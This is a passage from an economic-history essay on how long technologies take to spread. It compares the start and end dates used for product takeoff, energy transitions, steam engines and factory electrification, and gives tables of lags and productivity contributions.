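The fall from 18 years to six also partly reflects what researchers could observe. If a product launched in 1975 needed 30 years to take off, researchers in 1997 could not have observed its takeoff. Statistical methods can account for such censored cases only if the products are in the sample, and a company that withdraws a product after three bad years may leave no sales series.

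In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus (2002) studied American consumer and industrial products from the previous century and a half. They found that the entry of new firms explained the timing of sales takeoff better than the usual explanation, that prices fall until many people can afford the product. They interpret this to mean that the first versions on sale are primitive, and sales take off after competitors have entered and improved the product. Like the failure of McCormick's first reapers, this weakens the case for treating first sale as the date when a technology became viable.

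### How fast energy systems change

Energy researchers had much the same argument in 2016, with more at stake, because the speed of past transitions affects how quickly people think countries can stop using fossil fuels. Many historians of energy believed that these transitions take several decades or even a century. In *How Long Will It Take?*, Benjamin Sovacool collected ten counterexamples and measured how long each technology took to go from 1 to 25 percent of its market. Air conditioning took 16 years in the United States, gas stoves took three in Indonesia, and cars that run on either gasoline or ethanol took one in Brazil.

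Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet replied to Sovacool in *Apples, Oranges, and Consistent Comparisons of the Temporal Dynamics of Energy Transitions*, objecting that he had compared changes of very different sizes and started counting at different stages of development. Replacing one appliance in one country is a much smaller job than replacing the energy system of a continent. Several of the quick cases also began with technology that was ready to use, such as the gas stoves in Indonesia. Brazil's government had promoted ethanol as a fuel since 1975, so drivers could already buy it at filling stations across the country when carmakers introduced the new cars in 2003. Counted from 1975, the transition took about 30 years instead of one.

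Sovacool and Frank Geels replied that the length of a transition depends on how one defines it, and that governments which set out to bring one about might do it faster than the historical record suggests. The first point is right, but it applies equally to the fast cases. Which measure is better depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Indonesia's three years are a sensible guide if a government plans to hand out stoves that other countries have used for decades, but not if the question is how long it will take to develop a kind of power station that nobody has yet sold.

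*Measuring the Duration of Formative Phases for Energy Technologies*, by Nuno Bento and Wilson, treats the disagreement as a measurement problem. The formative phase is the early period in which a technology takes shape before it grows quickly. Bento and Wilson tried several indicators for its start, such as invention and first commercial use, and several for its end, such as a small share of the eventual market. On the curve with r = 0.2, ending the phase at 10 percent of potential users instead of 2.5 percent adds about seven years. For a technology that spreads half as fast, it adds almost 15 years. The choice of indicator has the largest effect on the slowest technologies, the ones people cite to show that transitions take a long time.

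### When an invention became possible

All of these lags begin with an invention, but inventions also take time to appear once the things they depend on exist. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, tried to estimate this wait in a 2026 article, which (Roughly) Daily reprints at length. He used an AI model, Claude, which gave two dates for each of 166 inventions: the earliest at which someone could plausibly have made it, and the earliest at which making it would have been straightforward.

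For 90 percent of the inventions, the "straightforward" date was at most 50 years before the actual one, and for more than half it was at most ten. The "plausible" date was within 50 years of the actual one for 64 percent. But 30 inventions came more than a century after they were possible, including eight that came more than a thousand years after. The gaps were longest for medical inventions and shortest for electronic ones, though electronic products were the slowest group in Enos's list. Both results can be right because Potter's interval ends where Enos's begins. People may have invented electronic devices soon after the physics allowed it and then needed a long time to turn them into products.

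Potter wrote that he "wouldn't swear to its accuracy" and described the dates as an AI's best guess rather than an analysis by experts. The model was trained on historical accounts that include, for example, when people invented the transistor and which discoveries historians consider essential to it, so it may put the date an invention became possible close to the date it was actually invented just by following the standard history. Asking the same question many times would show how stable the answers are, but not whether they share this bias. Having specialists date a sample of the inventions without seeing the model's answers would be a better check, although specialists also know the actual history.

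The estimates are more useful for sorting inventions by what held them up. Potter found that the obstacle was far more often missing technology than missing science. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light engine, not a new theory of flight. Sometimes the obstacle was a lack of demand. Elisha Otis's safety brake for elevators had to wait until people wanted elevators, and barbed wire perhaps had to wait until ranchers wanted to fence very large areas. In such cases an invention was possible well before it was worth making, so a long gap doesn't mean that anyone was slow.

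Potter also found that the gaps shrank over time. Of the 30 inventions that came more than a century late, 29 date from before 1900. He reads this as a sign that people now notice opportunities sooner. He may be right, but another explanation is that in 1800 many simple devices had been possible for centuries without being invented, and inventors have since made many of them. Most later inventions depend on recent components, so they couldn't have been made much earlier. The list also leaves out anything that has been possible since 1900 but hasn't been made yet. Those gaps are already longer than a century, and nobody knows how many there are.

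Other writers choose inventions that seem to have taken unusually long. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* mentions essays on the bicycle, the cotton gin, the threshing machine, the steam engine and the wheel, and argues that asking why an invention took so long is interesting only if the wait was abnormally long. This criterion suits essays, but averaging such cases would greatly overstate the typical lag because writers chose them for their long lags. Enos, by contrast, chose cracking processes that had succeeded.

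The bicycle's estimated delay also depends on what counts as the invention. The dandy horse, its two-wheeled wooden predecessor, is among the most delayed inventions in Potter's exercise because a carpenter in antiquity could have built one. But it wasn't much use for transport. A practical bicycle needed the manufacturing methods of the later nineteenth century, so its delay was short.

Ballpoint pens and zippers, which are also in Enos's list, have the same problem. Potter's list includes John Loud's pen of 1888, which worked badly and didn't sell. Enos starts from László Bíró's pen of 1938 and gets a lag of six years to the first commercial sale in 1944. But for the zipper, Enos starts from Whitcomb Judson's fastener of 1891, which Potter places among the early versions that weren't very useful, and gets 27 years. If Enos had treated the pen the same way as the zipper, its lag would be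 56 years and the average for all 35 inventions would rise from 13.6 to 15.1. Loud's pen is a candidate for the start date only because Bíró's later succeeded, and neither pen would be listed if nobody had ever made a good ballpoint.

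## Steam power: engine counts and national productivity estimates

Historians of steam also have to choose among at least five early versions. The first is Thomas Savery's steam pump, patented in 1698. It filled a vessel with steam and then cooled it, so that the steam condensed and air pressure pushed water up into the vessel. It could draw water up only about 20 feet, which was not enough for most mines. Newcomen's engine of 1712 instead condensed the steam under a piston. The piston pulled down one end of a beam and the other end worked a pump, so miners could reach deep workings by lengthening the pump rods. But every stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next had to reheat it. According to figures that Crafts collects, the engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

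The engine Watt patented in 1769 condensed steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and cut coal consumption to 12.5 pounds. In the 1780s Watt and his rivals found ways to make an engine turn a wheel, which was necessary for driving machinery directly.

Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engine of about 1802 released its steam into the air instead of condensing it. This made it small and cheap enough to put on wheels, but it burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's. A decade later in Cornwall, Trevithick and Woolf saved fuel by letting high-pressure steam expand in the cylinder and then condensing it. Most mills did not adopt high-pressure engines until after the 1840s, when reliable high-pressure boilers became available. Their engines then burned about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. The start date for the "high-pressure engine" can therefore be 1802, about 1812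 or the 1840s.

### Where each engine paid

According to *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024), Newcomen's engine was profitable only in coal mines, where fuel was practically free, and in Cornwall's tin and copper mines, where the ore was valuable enough to cover the fuel bill. Almost everyone else had a cheaper source of power, usually a waterwheel.

Fuel economy mattered much more where coal was expensive. For an engine running 3,800 hours a year, cutting consumption from 12.5 to 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour saves nearly 13 tons a year for each horsepower. That saving is worth about £3 with coal at 5 shillings a ton and almost £13 at 20 shillings. Crafts puts the full yearly cost of a horsepower in a Manchester textile mill in 1830 at about £20, so a saving of £13 would have been a strong reason to change engines and a saving of £3 a weak one.

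This is roughly how the high-pressure engine spread. By the early 1830s, improved engines were saving Cornish mines £84,300 a year in coal. Lancashire's mill owners had cheap coal, would have had to pay more for the equipment, and needed very steady motion, which the Cornish engine didn't provide. French manufacturers, who paid much more for coal, were already buying Woolf's engines in the 1820s.

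Coal prices don't fully explain the timing of adoption, and in London the buyers do seem to have been late. The Cornish engine was a pump, which a waterworks needs, and coal cost more in London than in Cornwall. Yet the East London Waterworks didn't install one until 1838, and its managers insisted on a penalty if the engine failed to perform as promised. Many engineers outside Cornwall thought the reported fuel savings were impossible, and the theory of heat that explained them came only around 1850.

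On steamships, coal took up cargo space. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but ships of that time burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and on a long voyage the coal left too little room for anything else. Consumption fell to 5 pounds by the early 1850s and had halved again by 1870, when the longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles. Routes from Britain to California and the Far East became viable only by the 1890s. The date of viability could therefore be the 1850s or the 1890s, depending on the route, and both are more than 80 years after Watt's patent.

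### Engines and horsepower

Edquist and Henrekson cite a count of 2,191 steam engines in British mining and manufacturing by 1800, about half of them at mines. The figure comes from a list of engines built during the eighteenth century. The list gives the year each engine was built but not the year it stopped working, so fewer than 2,191 may have been running in 1800.

Horsepower is a better measure than engine counts because engines differed so much in size. The table shows the historian John Kanefsky's estimates, as reported by Crafts, along with the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in the money of the time. The 1760 cost is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the others are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal.

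| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Steam's share of all power, including wind | Yearly cost per steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6 percent | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21 percent | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 47 percent | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90 percent | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98 percent | £4.0 (1910) |

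(Edquist and Henrekson give 160,000 for steam in 1830, from the same thesis.) Steam power equalled water power in 1830, 118 years after Newcomen's engine and 61 years after Watt's patent. If steam's share followed a logistic curve between 1760 and 1800, it passed a lower adoption threshold of 10 percent around 1776, only seven years after Watt's patent. Watt's first engines were only just starting work then, so nearly all of that 10 percent came from older designs, and the seven years don't measure how fast Watt's engine spread.

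American factories switched to steam later than British ones. Edquist and Henrekson report that steam supplied 5 percent of manufacturing power in the United States in 1838 and about four-fifths in 1899. By Crafts's account, steam became cheaper than water in most places only in the 1850s and overtook it in the 1860s. Other estimates, which Edquist and Henrekson call crude, show the United States already ahead of Britain in total steam power in 1840, with 760,000 horsepower against 620,000, but these include railways and ships. In manufacturing alone, Britain had roughly 350,000 horsepower of steam in the late 1830s and the United States had 36,100.

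The British figures may also be much too low. Kanefsky based his 1870 estimate partly on the Factory Returns, reports by government inspectors. Bottomley checked them for one county, Suffolk, by listing every fixed steam engine he could find in newspapers, tax records, trade directories and engine makers' registers. The inspectors reported three engines there in 1850, and he found 66. Most of the gap arose because the inspectors then covered only textile mills. By 1870 they were supposed to cover most manufacturing, but they reported 1,792 horsepower in use in Suffolk. Bottomley's figure for the whole county, including flour mills and farms, is almost 5,200. Extrapolating from Suffolk, he estimates that Britain and Ireland had 3.3 million horsepower in 1870, 60 percent more than Kanefsky estimated.

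Suffolk is a risky county to generalise from because it was mainly agricultural. The new national total assumes that inspectors missed manufacturing engines at the same rate in Lancashire, but they had been visiting cotton mills since the 1830s and may have known those mills better. Bottomley argues that omissions elsewhere were probably worse, because Suffolk was one of only eight English counties to make a full return and had an unusually diligent inspector. The inspectors also missed most of the steam power in Suffolk's silk mills, even though the law had covered those mills from the start. His evidence that the official count was too low is convincing, but the figure of 60 percent is much less certain. If inspectors also overlooked waterwheels, steam's share of total power may not change much.

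### What steam saved

In his 1978 book on steam power in Britain, Nick von Tunzelmann estimated how much difference the engines made, which a count of engines doesn't show. He used social savings, a method Robert Fogel had developed for American railroads. It measures how much more the work a technology did in a given year would have cost with the next best alternative. Von Tunzelmann calculated that replacing Watt's engines with Newcomen's in 1800 would have cost about 0.11 percent of national income, and replacing every steam engine with water and wind power about 0.2 percent. Bruland and Smith (2013), in *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution*, note that he included the pirate copies of Watt's engine and still found that its effect was smaller and later than many historians had supposed.

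The calculation assumes that a substitute existed at some price, and Bottomley argues that often none did. In 1858 an engineer told the town of Bury St Edmunds that the local river didn't fall far enough to raise its water supply, and the steam engine the town installed the next year produced only about 8 horsepower. London's four main sewage pumping stations needed 2,528 horsepower. A good waterwheel produced about 40, and the streams near the sewers probably couldn't have turned even one. These are strong examples, but they date from the mid-nineteenth century or later, so they show that steam became hard to replace as towns grew and are weaker evidence against von Tunzelmann's figure for 1800.

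Crafts uses social savings differently, to measure improvements in steam power itself. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. He multiplies the difference by the horsepower installed at the later date:

saving = (£7.9 − £4.0) × 9.659 million horsepower = about £37.7 million a year

This was 1.84 percent of national output, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year when spread over 40 years. Because the calculation compares later steam engines with earlier ones, it doesn't depend on whether a waterwheel could have done the job. It assumes that firms would have used as much power at the old price. Many would have used less, so this assumption makes the figure too high.

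### Steam's contribution to growth

Crafts combines these savings with the effect of giving each worker more steam-powered equipment. The table shows how many percentage points steam added to the yearly growth of British labour productivity. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows only the gains in efficiency.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total | Efficiency gains only |
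|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Labour productivity grew by about 1.65 percent a year between 1831 and 1873, so even at its peak, steam accounted for only about a quarter of the growth. That peak came in 1850–70, about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Crafts's 80-year lag from Watt is shorter because it ends when steam's large effects began.

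Railways produced most of the early gain. The first major line, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened in 1830, and over the next 20 years railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 percent a year. Railway profits averaged 0.6 percent of national income, so this added 0.14 percentage points to annual national growth (22.8 × 0.006). From 1850 to 1870 railway capital per worker grew by only about 6 percent a year, but the profit share had risen to 2.1 percent, so the contribution was nearly the same. Railways therefore had a noticeable effect on national growth within 20 years of the first major line's opening. Stationary engines took far longer, and their contribution was largest after 1870.

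Bottomley's higher count would change the estimated size of steam's contribution more than its timing. If the contribution of stationary engines in 1850–70 rose in proportion to the count, by 60 percent, it would be about 0.19 points instead of 0.12, and the total would be 0.48 instead of 0.41. Stationary engines contributed so little before 1830 that even doubling their contribution would leave steam adding less than 0.05 points a year.

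One objection to the totals is that, without steam, investors would have put their money into something else. Edquist and Henrekson cite the economic historian Alexander Field, who thinks the alternatives, such as canals, would have been only slightly worse. On this view, only the efficiency gains in the last column of the table count as steam's contribution. This cuts the contribution for 1830–50 from 0.20 points to 0.04, because most of the total came from building railways rather than running them better.

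The objection also moves the end date of the lag by 20 years, even though the engines and the data are the same. Steam's contribution jumps tenfold around 1830 if all the equipment is included, but the first substantial contribution comes after 1850 if only efficiency gains are counted. Field's version depends on the substitutes being nearly as good, and canals could hardly have replaced every railway at a small extra cost.

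The figures leave out gains in other industries, which would raise steam's estimated contribution. Crafts thinks these spillovers were small before 1850. Von Tunzelmann had found that inventors developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow large. Later spillovers may have mattered more. The American Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, used less fuel and ran more smoothly. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argue that it let manufacturers gather in cities and work on a larger scale, though they found no clear evidence that it prompted inventions in the industries that used it. If most spillovers came after 1850, including them would raise steam's estimated contribution without shortening its lag.

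Some of steam's effects wouldn't appear in productivity figures. Bottomley cites an estimate that spending on sanitation explains up to 60 percent of the fall in urban deaths in England between 1861 and 1900, and most towns needed steam to run the pumps.

### Edquist and Henrekson's comparison

Edquist and Henrekson compared the effects of steam, electricity and computing on productivity. For steam, they asked whether the gains came from making engines or from using them. Productivity grew fast in the industries that used steam intensively, especially textiles and railways. Engine makers accounted for less than 1 percent of British output between 1760 and 1860, too little to affect national productivity much. The price of steam power had halved by the mid-1850s, which suggests that the makers had become more productive, but there is no direct evidence of this. The gains from electricity also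 came mainly in the industries that used it, while the gains from computing were largest among the makers of the technology. Part of this difference may come from measurement, since statisticians in some countries adjust computer prices for quality, and there are no consistent quality-adjusted prices for steam engines.

They conclude that the long series of later improvements raises growth, rather than the original invention. They measure their lags from Newcomen and Watt to 1850, but the growth estimates they print have no break in that year. Crafts's version has a single period from 1831 to 1873, with higher productivity growth than in the period before. Older estimates by Charles Feinstein put the rise even earlier, with total factor productivity growth increasing from 0.2 percent a year before 1800 to 1.3 percent in the three decades after. The rise in steam's own contribution after 1850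 is the stronger reason for choosing that date.

The next table counts from each engine to three possible end events, using 1842 for the boilers of the early 1840s.

| Start event | Steam matches water power in Britain, 1830 | Edquist and Henrekson's end date, 1850 | Stationary engines enter the period of their largest contribution, 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savery's patent, 1698 | 132 | 152 | 172 |
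| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 118 | 138 | 158 |
| Watt's patent, 1769 | 61 | 81 | 101 |
| Trevithick's engine, about 1802 | 28 | 48 | 68 |
| Boilers for high-pressure mill engines, 1842 | 12 years before the start | 8 | 28 |

The bottom row matters for Edquist and Henrekson's claim that high-pressure steam took 20 to 40 years to raise productivity, no longer than electricity or computing. Just before giving that range, they quote a finding by Crafts and Terence Mills that steam contributed most to industrial output after 1870. If they were counting from the boilers to the 1870s, the lag is about 30 years, in the middle of their range. Counting from Trevithick's engine instead makes it almost 70 years, longer than the 40 to 50 they give for electricity and computing. If the end date is 1850, as it is for their other steam lags, the lag is 38 years from the Cornish engines of about 1812 and 48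 years from Trevithick's engine, which is still no longer than the upper estimate for the later technologies, but only just.

Comparing technologies from the stage of early commercial use favours Trevithick's date as the starting point. But his engine was a poor choice for a mill owner who wanted to save coal, so there is also a good case for starting from the Cornish engine.

Steam already supplied as much power as water by 1830, when most mills still used low-pressure engines. This is a problem for Edquist and Henrekson's suggestion that steam's potential had to wait for high pressure. In Suffolk, Bottomley found 16 engines in 1837, after which steam power doubled every six or seven years until 1870. That growth began before high-pressure engines were common in industry, and he links it to cheaper coal, which arrived by sea as shipping costs fell. A low-pressure engine was good enough for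 those buyers once they could afford the fuel. Measured from the mid-1780s, when Watt's engines could first drive mill machinery, the lag is about 45 years to 1830, which is similar to the lags for electricity and computing, or about 65 years to 1850, which is longer.

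## Electricity: factory power records and productivity data

Electricity has as many possible start dates as steam, but its spread through factories is easier to measure because the US census recorded the horsepower of factory motors about every ten years from 1889.

### What a factory owner could buy at each date

In 1831 Michael Faraday found that moving a magnet near a coil of wire produces a current. For decades afterward, people who wanted a strong current still relied on batteries. The batteries' cost and short life kept electric lighting from spreading in the 1850s, according to *Steam and Electricity, Part 1* (2023). The self-excited dynamo of 1867 powered its magnets with part of its own current, so a steam engine could produce a strong current without batteries. But factory owners still had no suitable motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of motors in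 manufacturing to about 1883.

Thomas Edison's lamp of 1879 gave people a reason to buy electric current, though for light rather than power. The first central stations opened in 1881 and 1882. Edison's stations, which opened in London and New York in 1882, sold low-voltage direct current, which lost so much energy as heat in long wires that customers had to be nearby. Before 1885, most motors that ran on direct current had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, who had worked for Edison, then introduced larger, reliable motors. By late 1886, 250 of them were running in American cities, the largest with 15 horsepower.

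Whether a motor was worth buying depended on the size of the factory. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) gives figures from an 1891 lecture by the engineer Louis Bell. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5 pounds. Electric current commonly cost $6 per horsepower a month. At that price, Bell said, five horsepower cost no more than the wages of the man who looked after a small engine. In 1891, a small printing shop could therefore save money with a motor, while a large mill usually did better with steam.

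A large mill could do better with electricity if it had access to cheap water power some distance away. Alternating current made this practical because transformers can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it at the other end. Nikola Tesla invented an alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling one in 1892. This motor was cheaper, lighter and simpler than a direct-current one, but its speed was hard to vary.

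The power station at Niagara Falls, which many writers treat as the start of large-scale transmission, has at least three possible start dates. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, say it started up in 1894. According to Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, it first delivered power to a nearby factory on June 30, 1895. The line to Buffalo, more than 20 miles away, opened in 1896. Even then, a factory owner far from a line had to generate electricity on site or do without. In 1909, 64 percent of factory motor capacity still ran on current that manufacturers generated themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent.

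### From one shaft to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped throughout a room or the whole building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

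At first, owners who bought a large motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Devine found that a few old plants kept this arrangement until the 1960s.

In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which they divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Managers could stop one group while the others kept running, and put machines that did related work in the same workshop. Group drive also allowed different building designs. The Keating Wheel Company opened a factory in 1897 with workshops in six wings, which would have been very awkward to drive from a shaft in the main building.

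Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so the shafts were no longer needed. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved forward through the building instead of back and forth. Removing the overhead belts made room for cranes and better lighting. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

Unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times what group drive required. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products for unit drive, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many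 uses.

Energy savings were too small to justify all this. Fuel or purchased power was usually between 0.5 and 3 percent of a factory's production costs, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving is 0.75 percent of costs. The reported gains in output were much larger. F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, wrote in a 1901 summary that factories often produced 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His figures are likely to be too high, because he had co-founded a company that made electric motors and satisfied owners were probably more willing to report their results. But even a tenth of the gain he reported would have been worth more than the coal saved.

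### David's argument and the power records

Paul David made this history famous among economists with his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which sought to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. In 1899, almost 20 years after the first central stations, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly 20 more years to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. David argued that owners couldn't profitably scrap factories that still worked, and that the large gains came only when they could build new ones around electric power.

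The table, calculated from Devine's figures, compares the spread of motors with labour productivity in American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric motors, thousand horsepower | Share of capacity for driving machinery | Yearly growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 16 | 0.3 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 1899 | 475 | 4.8 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 25 percent | 1.3 percent |
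| 1919 | 15,612 | 53 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 78 percent | 5.6 percent |

If the share followed a logistic curve between these years, it passed 5 percent in 1899 and 50 percent in 1918. The 1918 estimate is slightly earlier than the 1920s date in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Motors would therefore have taken 19 years to go from 5 to 50 percent of capacity, compared with 87 years to reach 50 percent if the count starts with Faraday.

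The table's capacity figures can overstate electricity's share of the work done, because a factory that changed from group to unit drive could add several times as much motor capacity without using more power. If each horsepower of motor capacity did half as much work as a horsepower of steam or water power, electricity's share of the work passed 50 percent in about 1924, six years after its share of capacity did.

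Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when they estimate that electricity supplied 1 percent of horsepower in the median manufacturing sector. They reached that year by linear interpolation between figures for about 1890 and 1900, using data on 15 sectors. They had considered Edison's lamp and his New York station of 1882 as starting points, but wanted a date that didn't depend on choosing a famous event. By their account the era lasted 35 years, ending around 1929, when adoption levelled off. They were not sure that 1 percent was the right threshold, but wanted one they could also apply to computers.

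This rule leaves out the decades when hardly any factory could have used electricity, which makes the lag much shorter. The start year depends slightly on the estimation method. Adoption speeds up early on, so a straight line between two readings reaches 1 percent too soon. For all manufacturing, a straight line gives 1891 and a logistic curve gives 1893. Raising the threshold to 5 percent would move the start to 1899. The surge that began around 1919 came 20 to 28 years after these dates.

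The rule's bigger weakness as a measure of viability is that it depends on the median sector, so it leaves out early adopters until other industries catch up. Printing shops adopted motors early because they wanted clean, steady power. Electricity was already viable for a printer in 1891, when many steel or lumber companies still had good reason to wait.

### What caused the surge of the 1920s?

In the figures David and Wright use, total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by about 76 percent between 1919 and 1929, or more than 5 percent a year, after three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. They attribute this partly to unit drive and partly to cheaper electricity from utilities, as real electricity prices fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. They also give labour costs an important role. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages,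 relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to save labour, regardless of how their machines were powered.

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 groups of manufacturing industries. David and Wright think such a broad improvement must have had a common cause, and electricity was spreading through all of these industries. The economist Richard Langlois suggests that, because the improvement was so broad, it might be better to credit America's "institutional tolerance for creative destruction" than particular technologies such as electricity or the automobile (from his 2023 history of the American corporation, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023). The breadth of the improvement is consistent with both explanations. David and Wright also show that the industries where electricity spread furthest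 tended to get more output from each dollar of capital, which is better evidence for electricity. But those industries may also have been building more new factories, which would have been more efficient for other reasons.

A simple electrical explanation does not fit the timing well. Electricity's share of capacity rose by 20 percentage points from 1899 to 1909, by 28 in the next ten years and by 25 in the 1920s. If every conversion had brought the same gain, productivity growth should have risen before the First World War and peaked in the 1910s. Instead it was slightly lower in the 1910s than in the decade before. David's argument can explain this only if the motors that factories installed in the 1920s raised productivity far more than earlier ones, because owners were using them in better-designed buildings. Output per unit of capital fits this explanation, since it fell in every decade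 from 1879 to 1919 and then rose by half in the 1920s.

Data on individual factories give a more direct estimate of electricity's value. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) used reports that 714 North Carolina cotton mills made to the state between 1905 and 1926, because the original census forms for those years no longer exist. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926.

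Electrified mills had 12 percent higher total factor productivity than the others. Well-run mills may have electrified sooner, so Damron also compared each mill's change after it switched with changes at mills that hadn't. This lowered the estimated gain to 9 percent, and labour productivity showed a 10 percent gain. The mills didn't run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, and the extra power and machinery per worker explain little of the improvement. Damron credits reorganisation, although the state's reports don't describe how the mills arranged their machines. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, but this comparison doesn't correct for better management.

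These gains are much too small to produce the surge directly. If factories that switched gained 9 percent, and electricity's share rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s, manufacturing productivity would have risen by about 2 percent over the decade, compared with the actual rise of 76 percent. In North Carolina's other industries, electrified factories produced over 30 percent more per worker than the rest. Even if electricity caused that whole difference, it would have added less than 8 percent to manufacturing productivity.

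Yet Damron notes that David's 1990 article and a 2019 study by Gerben Bakker and colleagues credit electricity with between a quarter and half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing. Both results can be right if most of the benefit came from redesigning factories that already had electricity, or from building new ones. Comparing mills before and after they switched would miss much of that benefit. The national estimates may also be too high because they include gains that came from high wages, assembly lines or better management.

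In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus from it. This makes it less likely that the American surge reflects a general rule. A forecaster who uses that surge as the model for a new technology is choosing the country where the effect was easiest to see.

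### Earlier gains near cheap power

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) argue that the long delay was mostly due to where factories were. They used census data on 142 industries in American cities and their surrounding counties between 1890 and 1940. Industries that had used a lot of power before electricity arrived, such as flour milling, stood to gain most from a cheap new source. Fiszbein and colleagues tested whether these industries pulled further ahead of others in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant than in counties farther away. This comparison removes the effects of anything that helped every industry in a county, such as a good port, or helped a whole industry across the country.

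They found a gain in labour productivity of 4 percent by 1900 and about 11 percent by 1920, comparing an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. When they ignored location and compared only industries, the gain didn't appear until 1930. This suggests that economists using national industry data found a long lag because they averaged a few places with cheap electricity and many without it.

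It also challenges David's explanation. Near hydroelectric plants, the industries that used the most power had more capital per worker and a wider variety of jobs within about ten years of electricity's arrival. If factories there could reorganise so quickly, reorganisation may not have been the main obstacle elsewhere. Damron's evidence partly supports this, since North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify. But he found that company-owned factories were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, mainly because they had more capital. Access to a power line therefore wasn't enough for every factory.

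The evidence for 1920 is stronger than the evidence for 1900. Fiszbein and colleagues' main map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912, and some of those plants may not have existed in 1900. When they used only the 44 stations in an official list from 1900, the results were much less precise, and the gains they could still detect came by 1920. They also had electricity use by county and industry only for 1920, so they had to infer that electricity caused the earlier gains. In their 1920 estimates, 10 percent more electric horsepower per dollar of output goes with about 15 percent higher labour productivity. An effect that large is hard to attribute to motors alone, and hydroelectric plants may have helped these industries in other ways too.

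The gap between places near hydropower and places far from it also stopped widening after 1920, just as productivity surged nationally. Because the surge raised productivity equally in both kinds of place, it could have had causes other than electricity. The spread of cheap electricity to more counties could also explain the equal gains, but Fiszbein and colleagues find that electricity prices still varied with distance from hydropower plants in 1947.

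### How much the 40-year figure depends on its end date

The table shows the time from each start date to three possible end dates: the first local gains, the year motors reached half of factory capacity, and the start of the national surge in manufacturing productivity.

| Start event | Local gains near hydropower, by 1900 | Half of factory capacity, 1918 | National manufacturing surge, from 1919 |
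|---|---|---|---|
| Faraday's discovery, 1831 | 69 | 87 | 88 |
| Self-excited dynamo, 1867 | 33 | 51 | 52 |
| Edison's lamp, 1879 | 21 | 39 | 40 |
| First central stations, 1881 | 19 | 37 | 38 |
| 1 percent of power in the median sector, 1894 | 6 | 24 | 25 |
| Niagara line to Buffalo, 1896 | 4 | 22 | 23 |

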